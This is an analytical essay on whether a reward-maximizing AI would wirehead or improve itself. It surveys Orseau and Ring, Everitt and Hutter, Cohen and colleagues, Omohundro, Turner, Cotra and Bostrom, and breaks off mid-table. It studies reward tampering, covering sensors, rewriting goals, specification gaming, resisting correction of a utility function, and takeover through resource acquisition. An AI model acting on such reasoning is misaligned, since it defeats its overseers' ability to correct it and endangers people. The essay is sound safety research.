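### Giving up intelligence for reward

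The delusion box agents described so far can alter their observations but not themselves. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers agents that can modify their own code, in an environment that can read the code but not write to it. The paper introduces the "Simpleton Gambit" to examine whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Heinisch describes the gambit as a Faustian bargain in which the agent gets maximal utility in return for becoming a "Simpleton" that takes the same default action at every later step.

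This bargain is closer to the sceptic's argument than the delusion box is, because the agent has to choose between keeping its intelligence and receiving the maximum reward. A reinforcement-learning agent following AIXI's rule should accept. If it earns 0.6 per step and has a horizon of 100 steps, it expects 60 points if it refuses and 100 if it accepts. Becoming stupid doesn't reduce its reward, because the bargain guarantees the maximum whatever the Simpleton does.

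Accounts of the gambit differ on how far this generalizes. The wiki article *Simpleton Gambit* says that every utility maximizer would accept, because accepting brings the highest possible utility. It adds that an agent that wrongly believed it was being offered the gambit would do very badly, since it could no longer act to recover. Heinisch finds that the answer depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge its future, because the bargain changes that function. An agent that judges everything by the function it will have at the end always accepts, while one that counts the utility it will experience at each step accepts only if the future gain outweighs the immediate loss by its present standards. A commenter on her post proposed an agent that judges all future steps by its present function, and argued that it would refuse.

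Heinisch's account is more convincing, because "the highest possible utility" is ambiguous when the utility function is about to change. The ambiguity doesn't arise for a pure reward maximizer, which values only the number it will receive. So the gambit supports the claim that such an agent would give up its intelligence for a guaranteed maximum reward, but it is little evidence about a real machine, because nobody could give one that guarantee. According to Ring and Orseau, one result of the earlier paper was that such agents become "mortal", meaning that they can change their code so that it no longer maximizes their utility.

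### Separating the true reward from the received one

Delusion boxes let agents replace whole observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the part that concerns reward. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to some state of the world s. An evaluator looks at s and issues a true reward, which the agent never sees. The reward it does see has passed through a *self-delusion function* d, which depends on s because the agent's sensors are part of the world:

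received reward = d(true reward)

If nobody has tampered with the sensors, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, d turns every reward into 1.

Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it expects to win 60 per cent of its games if it plays properly. Its expected reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1), or 0.2. It could instead spend the game modifying its sensor and lose. The true reward would be −1, but the program would receive 1, because d(−1) = 1. A reinforcement-learning program would therefore tamper, even if tampering had only a 61 per cent chance of working. A program whose utility function valued the position on the board would play, because it would value tampering at −1.

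Everitt and Hutter show that wireheading can't be prevented just by having the agent treat rewards as evidence of what its designers want instead of as the goal itself, as is commonly suggested. Suppose the program considers a certain final position equally likely to be a win or a loss. If it leaves the sensor alone, the position has an expected value of 0. If it fixes the sensor at 1, it can predict that it will receive a 1, conclude that the position is a win, and value it at 1. The program is trying to achieve what its designers value, but it has manufactured its own evidence about what that is. In general, an unrestricted agent of this kind gives each action the same value as a reinforcement-learning agent would.

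Everitt and Hutter's solution is to forbid any action for which the agent's two estimates of the probability of a reward differ. One estimate comes from what the agent expects the sensor to report, and the other from what it believes about the value of the state itself. With the sensor fixed at 1, the program expects a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the position give that reward a probability of only one half, so fixing the sensor is forbidden. They prove that, with such actions forbidden, the agent's calculation depends only on the expected utility of the state and not on the received reward.

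The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists and that the two estimates agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that how to robustly design the estimates to agree is still an open question. Even in a model descended from AIXI, tampering results from how the agent uses rewards and which actions its designers allow it to consider, so it isn't an inevitable result of learning from rewards.

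Researchers have also tested computable relatives of AIXI in AIXIjs, a simulation platform that includes gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect reward. They started with an agent entirely separate from its environment, then gave agents access to more and more of their own internal parts. They showed that the agents would exploit the opportunities for wireheading that this created, so tampering doesn't require unlimited computation. But the experimenters had put those opportunities within reach of a simple planner, and we can therefore learn little from the simulations about how hard it would be for a real machine to find and use such an opportunity.

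### Why more experience may not help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that no observation can show an agent that its reward is only a stand-in for something else, however intelligent the agent is. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box, or that it is whatever number the camera sees.

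As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, every observation fits both hypotheses equally well. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent receives 1, that refutes the hypothesis its designers hoped for, that the number on the box determines the reward. The designers could try to prevent this by ignoring the camera whenever something covers it. But the agent could still hypothesize that its reward is whatever number arrives at its memory. This is true of any physical machine, so the agent's experience can't refute it.

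To get from this ambiguity to the conclusion that the agent will interfere with its reward, Cohen and his colleagues need several assumptions, which can be put roughly as follows:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it could gain by learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
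4. An experiment to separate the hypotheses would cost it little.
5. With enough possible actions, it can probably find some way to intervene, unless there is a theoretical reason why it couldn't.
6. If it is advanced enough, it can defeat less capable agents that try to stop it.

They accept that most of these assumptions are disputable or could be avoided by a suitable design. For instance, a system that imitates people instead of planning for reward has no reason to run the experiment. The argument would also fail under Everitt and Hutter's restriction, which forbids some actions even when they look likely to increase reward.

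Designers might try to break the third assumption by giving the agent a strong initial belief in the intended hypothesis, but the belief would have to be extremely strong. In the lever example, testing is worthwhile once the horizon exceeds (1 − P)/P steps, which is about a million if P is one in a million. A machine acting a thousand times per second would take a million steps in 17 minutes. A small probability that tampering works is therefore enough to motivate an agent with a long horizon to test it, provided the test sacrifices little reward and the agent can recover from a failure. If engineers would notice the test and switch the machine off, the fourth assumption fails and the agent might never run the test.

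A more fundamental objection is that the argument assumes an agent that plans by comparing hypotheses about where its reward comes from. AIXI does this, but a system whose behaviour was shaped by rewards during training may not. Still, the argument is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence alone would lead a reward maximizer back to the intended goal.

### Why AIXI has nothing to improve

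None of these results compares tampering with self-improvement. The agent with the delusion box chooses between using it and doing ordinary work in the inner environment, and the chess program chooses between tampering with its sensor and playing chess. Of the four plans in the earlier table, the models cover only "carry on as before" and "tamper", not the two that involve improvement.

Self-improvement is missing from these models because AIXI couldn't carry it out. AIXI already considers every computable environment and uses unlimited computation to find the best plan, and its decision rule assumes that it will choose equally well at every future step. More intelligence would therefore change none of its choices. AIXI also has no way to modify itself, because the program that chooses its actions is outside the environment it can act on. *The Problem with AIXI* lists the lack of self-improvement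 and AIXI's inability to take account of its own death among the signs of this separation.

In the delusion box model, no plan can earn more than 1 per step, and the box provides 1 per step immediately. So no plan can do better than using the box, including one that begins with becoming more intelligent. This is the best support that the sceptic can get from these models, but it holds only because the box is available from the start, is safe and takes no effort to use. In the worked example, improving first was the best plan for a machine that couldn't yet break in. Ring and Orseau's calculation doesn't show how often real machines would be in that position, because it leaves out the effort of getting to the box.

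Ring and Orseau do mention one self-improving design, the Gödel machine. Proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, it rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite would serve its objective. They say in a footnote that this design wouldn't prevent an agent from using the delusion box. This makes sense, because proving that a change will bring more reward doesn't make the reward a better objective. But they don't say there whether such a machine would tamper before it had improved itself much or only afterwards.

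A real machine has limited time and memory, so it can only approximate the calculation that AIXI performs. Becoming more capable can be valuable to it because a better approximation may earn it more reward. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* develops a framework in which an agent learns a model of its own calculations of future value. Hibbard observes that real agents should be able to predict that greater resources will increase their future utility. Such an agent can at least compare improving itself with tampering with its reward. Its choice will depend on how much it would gain from each, how soon, and at what risk.

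The mathematics of that comparison is also harder, because an agent that rewrites itself has to predict the behaviour of a successor that may be more intelligent than it is. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof about its effects. If such an agent can reason too powerfully about itself, its logic becomes inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes, but if its self-reasoning is too weak, it can't approve even obviously good ones. This problem might slow self-improvement, but it is unrelated to a preference for wireheading.

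### Reward learners that don't model themselves

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggest in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that a reward learner may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself. A machine that doesn't represent its own program as part of the world can't plan to change that program, however much reward the change would bring. This differs from the wireheading argument, in which the machine lacks a motive to improve itself.

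The suggestion is sound for an agent modeled closely on AIXI. Any such agent that can actually run must be a computable approximation, so it has a great deal to gain from better software or hardware. But its plans treat its choices as coming from outside the world, and it might not represent them as the output of a machine that it could upgrade. Heinisch argues that a powerful agent running on real hardware must take into account how its actions affect its own source code and data. She also thinks such an agent might learn to predict itself if a simplified model of its own workings became one of the simplest explanations of its observations, though she is far from sure.

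A system that learns from rewards can also have a self-model. Hibbard's framework includes one by design, and researchers have since developed variants of AIXI that predict their own actions. So the footnote is better understood as an objection to one type of reward learner than to all of them.

The sceptic's two arguments partly conflict. The case for early tampering relies on the machine understanding its own workings. A machine with no model of itself may not know that its reward is a number in its own memory, and so wouldn't think of overwriting it. Such a machine would be less likely to improve itself, but also less likely to wirehead. It might still learn to cover a sensor or threaten Bob, since these are events in the outside world.

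## The reply that a capable AI would care about the world and not the signal

The most common reply to the wireheading argument denies its first premise, that the AI is a reward maximizer. An AI with a utility function over states of the world gains nothing by setting its own reward signal to the maximum, and it can keep improving itself as long as that helps it change the world. Researchers have proved versions of this claim for idealized agents. But the proofs assume an agent that already has a suitable kind of goal, so they don't show whether the AIs people train would have one.

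### Omohundro's chess machine and Yudkowsky's pill

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes the case informally with the chess machine mentioned earlier. The machine's utility function is the total number of games it will win, and it keeps a running count in memory. Suppose it expects to win 600 of its next 1,000 games. Before editing the count, it predicts what it would do after the edit. It would spend its time raising the count and win no games, so it values the edit at 0 and ordinary play at 600, regardless of the number in memory. Omohundro concludes that the machine would work hard to prevent such an edit.

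Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about a change of values. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can predict that taking it would make him more likely to kill someone. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky takes this to support a "folk theorem" that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility function.

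Both examples assume that the agent judges a change by the values it has before the change. They also assume that it predicts the effects correctly, which a more capable agent is more likely to do. A crude chess machine might edit its count without foreseeing that it would then stop playing.

However, capability doesn't determine what a machine values. In the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says the danger of wireheading "depends very critically" on how the designers formulate the utility function. If they tell a chess machine to maximize the register that counts its wins, it should increment the register directly instead of playing. A superintelligent machine with this goal would know that it was going to stop playing chess, but would have no reason to avoid this.

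Omohundro also argues that self-improving machines will become more consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. It would therefore have an incentive to remove the inconsistency and end up with an explicit utility function. But a reward maximizer already has consistent preferences, because it ranks every plan by the same number. The argument doesn't show that self-improvement would turn it into a machine that cares about the world.

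He allows three exceptions to the rule that machines preserve their utility functions. A machine might have a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, it might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory, or it might come to value retaliation in order to deter its enemies. A machine with a goal in the outside world does not give it up for an easier one in any of these cases.

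### Valuing the world through a learned model

A machine can't observe the state of the world directly and has only the data from its sensors. A designer who wants it to value clean floors has to say what that means given this limit.

*Learning What to Value* (Daniel Dewey, 2011) describes an agent that values histories of its own actions and observations according to a fixed rule U. The agent wouldn't swap U for a more generous rule, because it would judge the swap by U. It also has no reason to cover its sensors, as long as U takes their reliability into account. The history will include evidence of the tampering, so U can give no weight to the sensors' later readings. Most of the difficulty is then in designing a U that identifies corrupted evidence however the agent produces it.

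Another of Dewey's agents doesn't have a single fixed rule. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions and learns from its history h which of them are likely to be right. It values that history at

Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over every U in the pool

For example, a cleaning robot might think it equally likely that its owner wants a clean floor or a quiet house. If the owner asks for a clean floor, the probability of "clean" might rise to 0.9. Suppose the robot instead plays a recording of the owner's voice asking for quiet, which is easier to provide. Since h includes that the robot played the recording, a sensible P leaves both probabilities at one half, so the robot gains nothing by playing it.

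A cruder learning rule would take the recording at face value. The robot could then choose its values by choosing its evidence, and might choose the values that are easiest to satisfy. Stuart Armstrong (2015) studied this problem, "motivated value selection", and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. So an agent that never receives a reward can still do something very like wireheading, depending on how it learns.

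Hibbard defines utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears, but not what he believes about the dogs.

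One of his worked examples shows why such an agent would leave a delusion box alone. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent tries to guess the variable's next value and gets a utility of 1 each time it is right. It can see the variable, but it can also replace what it sees with anything it likes.

If the agent keeps watching, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875. If it replaces its observations, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching. But if its utility depended on matching what it *saw*, it could show itself its own guess at every step and average 1. The agent is equally intelligent in both cases, which differ only in what counts as a correct guess.

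Hibbard says that he is arguing from examples and hasn't proved that agents of this kind never deceive themselves. The agent in the example needs to observe the variable because it changes unpredictably. In a fully predictable environment, the agent would no longer need observations once it had learned an accurate model. It would then have nothing to gain from the box, but no strong reason to avoid it.

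A more serious difficulty is that the designers have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model. A utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy works only if the agent's model contains matches for "John Smith" and "healthy". Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. Yampolskiy finds it less obvious how to do this. He also points out that the agent may later revise the basic concepts in its model, so that its utility function refers to concepts that are no longer in the model.

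If designers can solve these problems, the agent has a motive to improve itself that tampering can't satisfy. Hibbard suggests that agents with model-based utility functions may want to observe their environment better, and may modify their own implementation to get more computing power. In his example, an agent with an unreliable sensor would make worse guesses, so it would benefit from building a better sensor.

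### Which agents would rewrite their own goals

An agent that cares about the world might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proved that it wouldn't if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that whether the agent makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates its own future.

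At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function, and the change uses no resources. This is as favourable to the sceptic as possible, since self-improvement does use resources.

They give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function so that every situation has a utility of 1. With invented numbers, continuing to play normally might score 0.6 per step by the AI's present utility function. After the change, the AI would score 1 per step by the new function but only 0.1 by the present one, because it would no longer care which moves it made and would seldom win.

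Each agent in the paper adds up the discounted utilities it predicts for successive steps. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if rewriting itself would not change them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts what its rewritten self would do.

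| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will choose its later actions | Value of working, per step | Value of rewriting, per step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | Its present or its rewritten self | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its rewritten self | 0.6 | 0.1 | Does not rewrite |

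With γ = 0.99, the hedonistic agent expects a total of 100 from rewriting its utility function and 60 from working. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always outputs 1, because this yields the maximum possible total, 1/(1 − γ).

The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options because it assumes it will go on playing chess as before. It might therefore rewrite itself by accident, and would then get 0.1 per step instead of the 0.6 it expected.

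The realistic agent compares 60 with 10 and keeps its utility function. Suppose a realistic agent is currently choosing the best actions according to its original utility function, and is considering a rewrite that would make it choose worse ones later. Keeping its present way of choosing has a strictly higher value, so it rejects the rewrite. The same reasoning applies to every later version of the agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore show that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard had shown only that one optimal agent would leave itself unchanged, and his statement was also true of ignorant agents.

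A realistic agent can still modify itself in some ways. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that would speed up its calculations without altering its behaviour much. In the earlier example with four plans, carrying on was worth 60 and spending 50 steps on improvement was worth 66.3. A realistic agent whose present utility function gave those figures would choose to improve, and would rank rewriting its goals last, at 10. The theorem doesn't cover this choice, because it assumes that the agent's decisions are already optimal. Such an agent has a motive to improve itself, which is missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

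### How far this answers the first premise

A hedonistic agent can predict and plan as well as a realistic one, so the result doesn't show that an agent will come to care about the world if it is intelligent enough. The hedonistic agent may understand that it will play terrible chess after the rewrite, but it judges that future by a utility function that gives chess no value. Capability protects an agent's goals only if the agent already judges the future by its present goals.

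Some writers who expect an intelligence explosion simply assume that a capable AI would care about the world and not the signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward learners aside in a footnote, because it is about a future AI with a utility function for states of affairs. It is reasonable to write about such an AI, but the sceptic is asking whether people will build one.

Even the realistic agent is safe only from rewriting its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess AI altering the chessboard program to give high rewards for lost games. If the AI's utility function is "the reward I receive", a realistic agent will preserve that function and tamper with the reward. It is still a reward maximizer, so the argument about the delusion box applies to it in full. To avoid this, it needs both a realistic way of judging the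 future and a utility function about the world.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what every rewrite would do. Researchers are still working out when agents keep their properties through a series of changes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, unlike the proof-based agents discussed earlier. These results are for idealized agents and do not guarantee that a machine people could build would keep its properties.

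Keeping a utility function fixed has drawbacks too. If the designers made a mistake in the function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn its values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. Designers therefore have reasons not to build a perfectly realistic agent, but these are not reasons to build a reward maximizer.

### Planning with the current reward function

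Everitt later applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, written with Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. They propose that an agent should judge future plans by the reward function it has now. It would choose a plan as follows:

1. The agent predicts the states of the world that a plan would lead to.
2. It applies its current reward function to those predicted states.
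3. It chooses the plan with the highest total.

An ordinary reward maximizer instead estimates how much reward it would actually receive, including any from a reward function it had altered. In the chess example, it predicts 1 per step after the rewrite. An agent that plans with its current reward function calculates 0.1, because the rewrite changes the program's later output but not the calculation in step 2. The designers can still express this agent's goal as a reward function, but the agent doesn't aim to maximize the reward it will receive.

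This requires the agent to have the reward function itself or a learned copy of it, not just a stream of numbers. That is easy if the function is a short program that scores a game. If the reward comes from people's judgements, the agent has to learn a model of those judgements, and a plan could score well because the model is wrong.

Like the realistic agent, an agent that plans this way may protect its reward function from later changes, because it predicts that a future self with a different one would pursue something else. Everitt and his co-authors also describe a version that ignores this effect and, much like the ignorant agent, has no incentive to resist a change. Both versions are still vulnerable to false inputs. If the reward function uses a dirt sensor's reading, the robot can cover the sensor without changing the function. The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the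 agent believes about the floor, which brings the design close to Hibbard's.

So even an agent with an explicit reward function needn't be a reward maximizer, and the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the first premise. But developers would have to choose this design and get it to work, and a proof that it is possible doesn't show that they will.

### Mistakes, clever parts and cheap shortcuts

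Yampolskiy, who considers wireheading an unsolved problem, objects that Gandhi's choice is unrealistically easy because Gandhi knows what the pill does. Someone with an unknown pill would have to analyze its composition and predict its effect on their body, and a perfect analysis is almost impossible. An AI that rewrites itself faces similar uncertainty about every change.

Recursive self-improvement involves many such changes, and a rational agent might accept a risky rewrite. Suppose a realistic agent scores 0.6 per step, and each successful rewrite adds 0.01. Every attempt also has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's goals, which would leave it permanently scoring 0.1 by its original utility function.

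Forty successful rewrites would raise the agent's score to 1. The chance that its goals survive all forty is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so its expected score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.1, or about 0.70. Ignoring the time the rewrites take, this is better than staying at 0.6, so the agent should go ahead even though it has about a one in three chance of losing its goals. If more careful checking cut the chance of corruption to 0.1 per cent per rewrite, the total risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

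This strengthens Yampolskiy's case that goals may not survive self-improvement, but it gives little support to the claim that self-improvement would stall, because the agent loses its goals by improving itself. There is also no particular reason a corrupted goal would be easy to satisfy. The agent might come to value something useless that still takes a lot of intelligence to get.

Yampolskiy also asks why people take drugs if intelligent agents avoid wireheading. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so those without a strong commitment have little reason to refuse. Someone like Gandhi, with a cause he would never give up, is close to being "wirehead proof". Hibbard is more optimistic, observing that most people avoid drugs when they understand how powerfully some drugs alter the way they evaluate their goals. The two views are compatible,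 and suggest that an AI with a firm goal in the world would leave its reward alone, but that one with weak or conflicting goals might not.

Armstrong raises a different possibility, that one part of an AI could deceive the rest. He imagines an AI with separate modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate them and make the final decision. The AI as a whole is supposed to care about the world, but the decision module's task is to pick the plan with the highest rating. If that module became far more capable than the others, it might learn to predict the rating module and choose actions that cause the rating module to give inflated ratings in future. It could even rewire the rating module and then protect it so that the ratings stay high.

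This could happen because self-improvement made the modules better at different rates, so an AI might begin with a utility function about the world and later behave like a reward maximizer. But the decision module would have to aim at high ratings over time, and Armstrong's example doesn't explain why designers or training would give it that aim. A module that only compares the ratings of its current plans and picks the highest won't try to raise future ratings, however capable it is. The possibility is more worrying for a system whose parts have all learned from feedback over long periods than for one whose decision module is a few lines of code.

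Alexey Turchin objects that an agent may still take shortcuts that it doesn't regard as cheating. It may refuse to falsify its observations or rewrite its goals, yet look for the easiest way to change the world so that it satisfies its utility function as written. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a utility of 1 whenever there is no dirt on the floor. It might lock everybody out of the house, or remove the floor. Its sensors would be accurate and its utility function unchanged, so neither Hibbard's proposal nor the theorem about realistic agents rules this out.

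This is specification gaming, not wireheading, but it could have the same effect on self-improvement. Once the house is locked, the robot has its maximum utility and little reason to become more intelligent. The sceptic could therefore drop the first premise and argue that every goal has an easy way to reach its maximum. This argument is strongest for goals with an upper limit that a machine can reach early. It is weak for Omohundro's chess machine, whose utility is the total number of games it wins, because it can always win more. A machine might also need to improve considerably before it could find or carry out the shortcut.

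### Whether training produces reward maximizers

The agents in these models have explicitly written goals and decision rules. Developers of modern AI instead train large neural networks, and they don't know exactly what goals the networks have learned. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If he is right, the first premise can be false even when nobody has taken precautions against wireheading.

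His argument is easiest to follow in a simple method of training called policy gradient. The network chooses an action a in a situation s, the training program calculates a reward R, and the program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, by

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make that action more probable, and α scales the adjustment. A reward of 1 makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a reward of 0 leaves the network unchanged. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent R, predict it or prefer a larger value of it. The training program uses R to adjust the network, which may never receive R as an input.

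The formula also responds only to actions that the network has taken. If the network never tries tampering during training, the program never reinforces it, even if tampering would bring more reward than any other available action. AIXI, in contrast, could choose to tamper without having done so before, because it had worked out that tampering would bring more reward.

Turner gives the example of an AI that learns to put trash in a bin while a person presses a button to reinforce it. The button strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognizing a piece of trash and reaching for it. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does, and considers pressing it. If its training has led it to care about getting trash into the bin, pressing the button wouldn't put any there. It would also reinforce button-pressing, and so make the AI care less about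 trash, which the AI could refuse for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

This is a strong objection to inferring that an AI is a reward maximizer because people trained it with rewards. Salib's example of the AI that collected keys also suggests that a network can acquire a goal other than its reward. But Turner's argument doesn't show that networks will never aim at reward, and he doesn't claim that it does. If thoughts about reward help a network choose well-rewarded actions, training can reinforce those thoughts like any others.

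Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022, in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, that training would favour a capable AI thinking about what will be rewarded. People make mistakes when they judge an AI's work, so it can sometimes score better by doing what they will reward than by doing what they want. Suppose the graders wrongly reward bad work over good on 5 per cent of tasks. An AI that always does what they want scores 0.95, while one that predicts their mistakes scores 1. Training would reinforce the higher-scoring behaviour, at least if the AI sometimes tries it. An AI that understands how developers train it could apply the same strategy to every task, instead of learning a separate goal for each.

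Turner's defenders can answer that training selects behaviour, not motives. An AI could score 1 because it wants reward, because it has learned many separate habits about what graders like, or because it has some other long-term goal and expects that scoring well will help it survive training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025) that all these motives can lead to highly rewarded behaviour, so training might produce any of them. This seems right, so the update formula can't settle the dispute by itself. People also have to consider which motives networks learn most easily, and examine how trained systems behave in situations where the motives would lead to different actions.

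The argument is weaker for systems that plan by predicting reward. Some game-playing programs learn a model that predicts the reward from each possible move, then search for the sequence of moves with the highest predicted total. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about the box and the camera applies most directly to planners of this kind, because their search is designed to maximize reward. Even so, such a program may not tamper straight away. If its model has learned only from play without tampering, it may wrongly predict that tampering would bring no reward, and the program would have to correct this error before its search favored tampering.

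"Seeking reward" can also mean several things for a trained AI, and not all of them lead to wireheading. An AI could aim to pass the tests it is given, to get a grader's approval, or to make the number that the training program records as high as possible. These aims may produce the same behaviour throughout training, because passing the tests wins approval and approval raises the number. They lead to different behaviour once the AI can edit the number directly. Only an AI that aims at the number would regard editing it as a complete success. One that wants to pass tests might tamper with the tests instead, but it might also decide that a tampered test was no longer one it wanted to pass.

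An AI may also care about reward only in the short term. In much of today's training, each task is scored separately, so an AI could learn to care only about its score on the present task. Such an AI might cheat whenever it could, but it wouldn't give up a good score now to gain control of its reward signal for the next million steps. The first premise of the sceptic's argument describes a more specific kind of agent, which cares about its total expected future reward, whatever causes it. Training might produce such agents, but evidence that an AI sometimes cheats for a higher score doesn't establish that it is one.

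## The reply that an AI controlling its reward would still want capability

Suppose the sceptic is right that the AI is a reward maximizer, that tampering was easier than improvement, and that the reward signal is now at its maximum. According to a second reply, the AI would still have a use for greater capability, because the signal may not stay there. Engineers could repair it, a rival could take over the computer, or the power could fail. This contradicts the sceptic's fourth premise, that further capability adds nothing once the signal has reached its maximum.

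### Bostrom's addict

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this reply in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People tend to picture a wireheaded AI as a heroin addict who has lost interest in the outside world. Bostrom answers that even an addict works to keep the supply coming. The AI would also be in a better position than the addict, since holding a number at its maximum need not take much of its time or intelligence. The Conversation calls such a machine a "super-junkie" and notes that its bliss need not come with a stupor. Bostrom's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

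1. The AI values only its reward signal, now and in the future.
2. Keeping the signal at its maximum occupies little of the AI's capacity.
3. Nothing else competes for the remaining capacity, because nothing else has any value to the AI.
4. There is always some chance that something will interrupt the signal.
5. More resources can always reduce that chance a little. The AI could add another backup system, or more computing power to search for dangers it has overlooked.
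6. So the AI goes on acquiring resources indefinitely.

The third step uses the sceptic's own point against them. In the earlier example, a working AI received 0.3 per step instead of 0.6 while it improved itself. A wirehead receives 1 per step whatever it does, so it loses no reward by improving itself.

Bostrom draws his conclusion only for an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it. A weaker AI has to consider that grabbing resources might provoke people into switching it off. He is also more cautious about intelligence than about resources. He expects an agent to value becoming more intelligent very highly if its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. But he allows that an agent might prefer less intelligence if more required too much time or computing power.

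A wirehead whose reward can't exceed 1 has a bounded goal. Once it had overcome every opponent, it might need stronger physical defenses more than greater intelligence. So Bostrom's argument supports the claim that a wirehead would stay active more strongly than the claim that it would keep improving itself. While it still had opponents, though, staying active would largely mean improving itself, since it would have to outwit them.

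Cohen and Hutter reach a similar conclusion in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular article in The Conversation that The Decoder republished. They return to the earlier example of the box and the camera, and describe an agent that has arranged for its camera to see a 1 and keeps trying to make it more probable that the camera will see a 1 forever. Extra energy could always help to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people, so the agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave people with no energy for things like growing food. Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

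Cohen and Hutter assume that an agent can gain this much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest. Both assumptions concern a machine that is already extremely capable, so their argument, like Bostrom's, mainly describes what a superintelligent wirehead would do. The sceptic is asking whether a less capable one would ever become superintelligent. In a longer essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that the probability of such a catastrophe is above 35 per cent. He reaches this figure by assigning his own probabilities to the assumptions, and one condition is that the agent plans over the long term.

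### What protection is worth

The planning horizon matters because "always a little safer" may not be worth much to a machine that discounts the future. Let h be the chance, at each step, that the AI permanently loses its captured signal and gets no reward from then on. It receives 1 now. With probability 1 − h it still has the signal at the next step, when its prospects are the same as they are now, only one step later. The value W of the captured signal is therefore

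W = 1 + γ(1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

If h is 0, this is the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Otherwise the risk has the same effect as more impatience, because the formula depends only on the product of γ and 1 − h. Suppose the AI could become capable enough to cut h from 0.01 to 0.001.

| γ | Value at h = 0.01 | Value at h = 0.001 | Value multiplied by | Largest one-off risk worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
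| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 1.81 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 5.50 | 82% |

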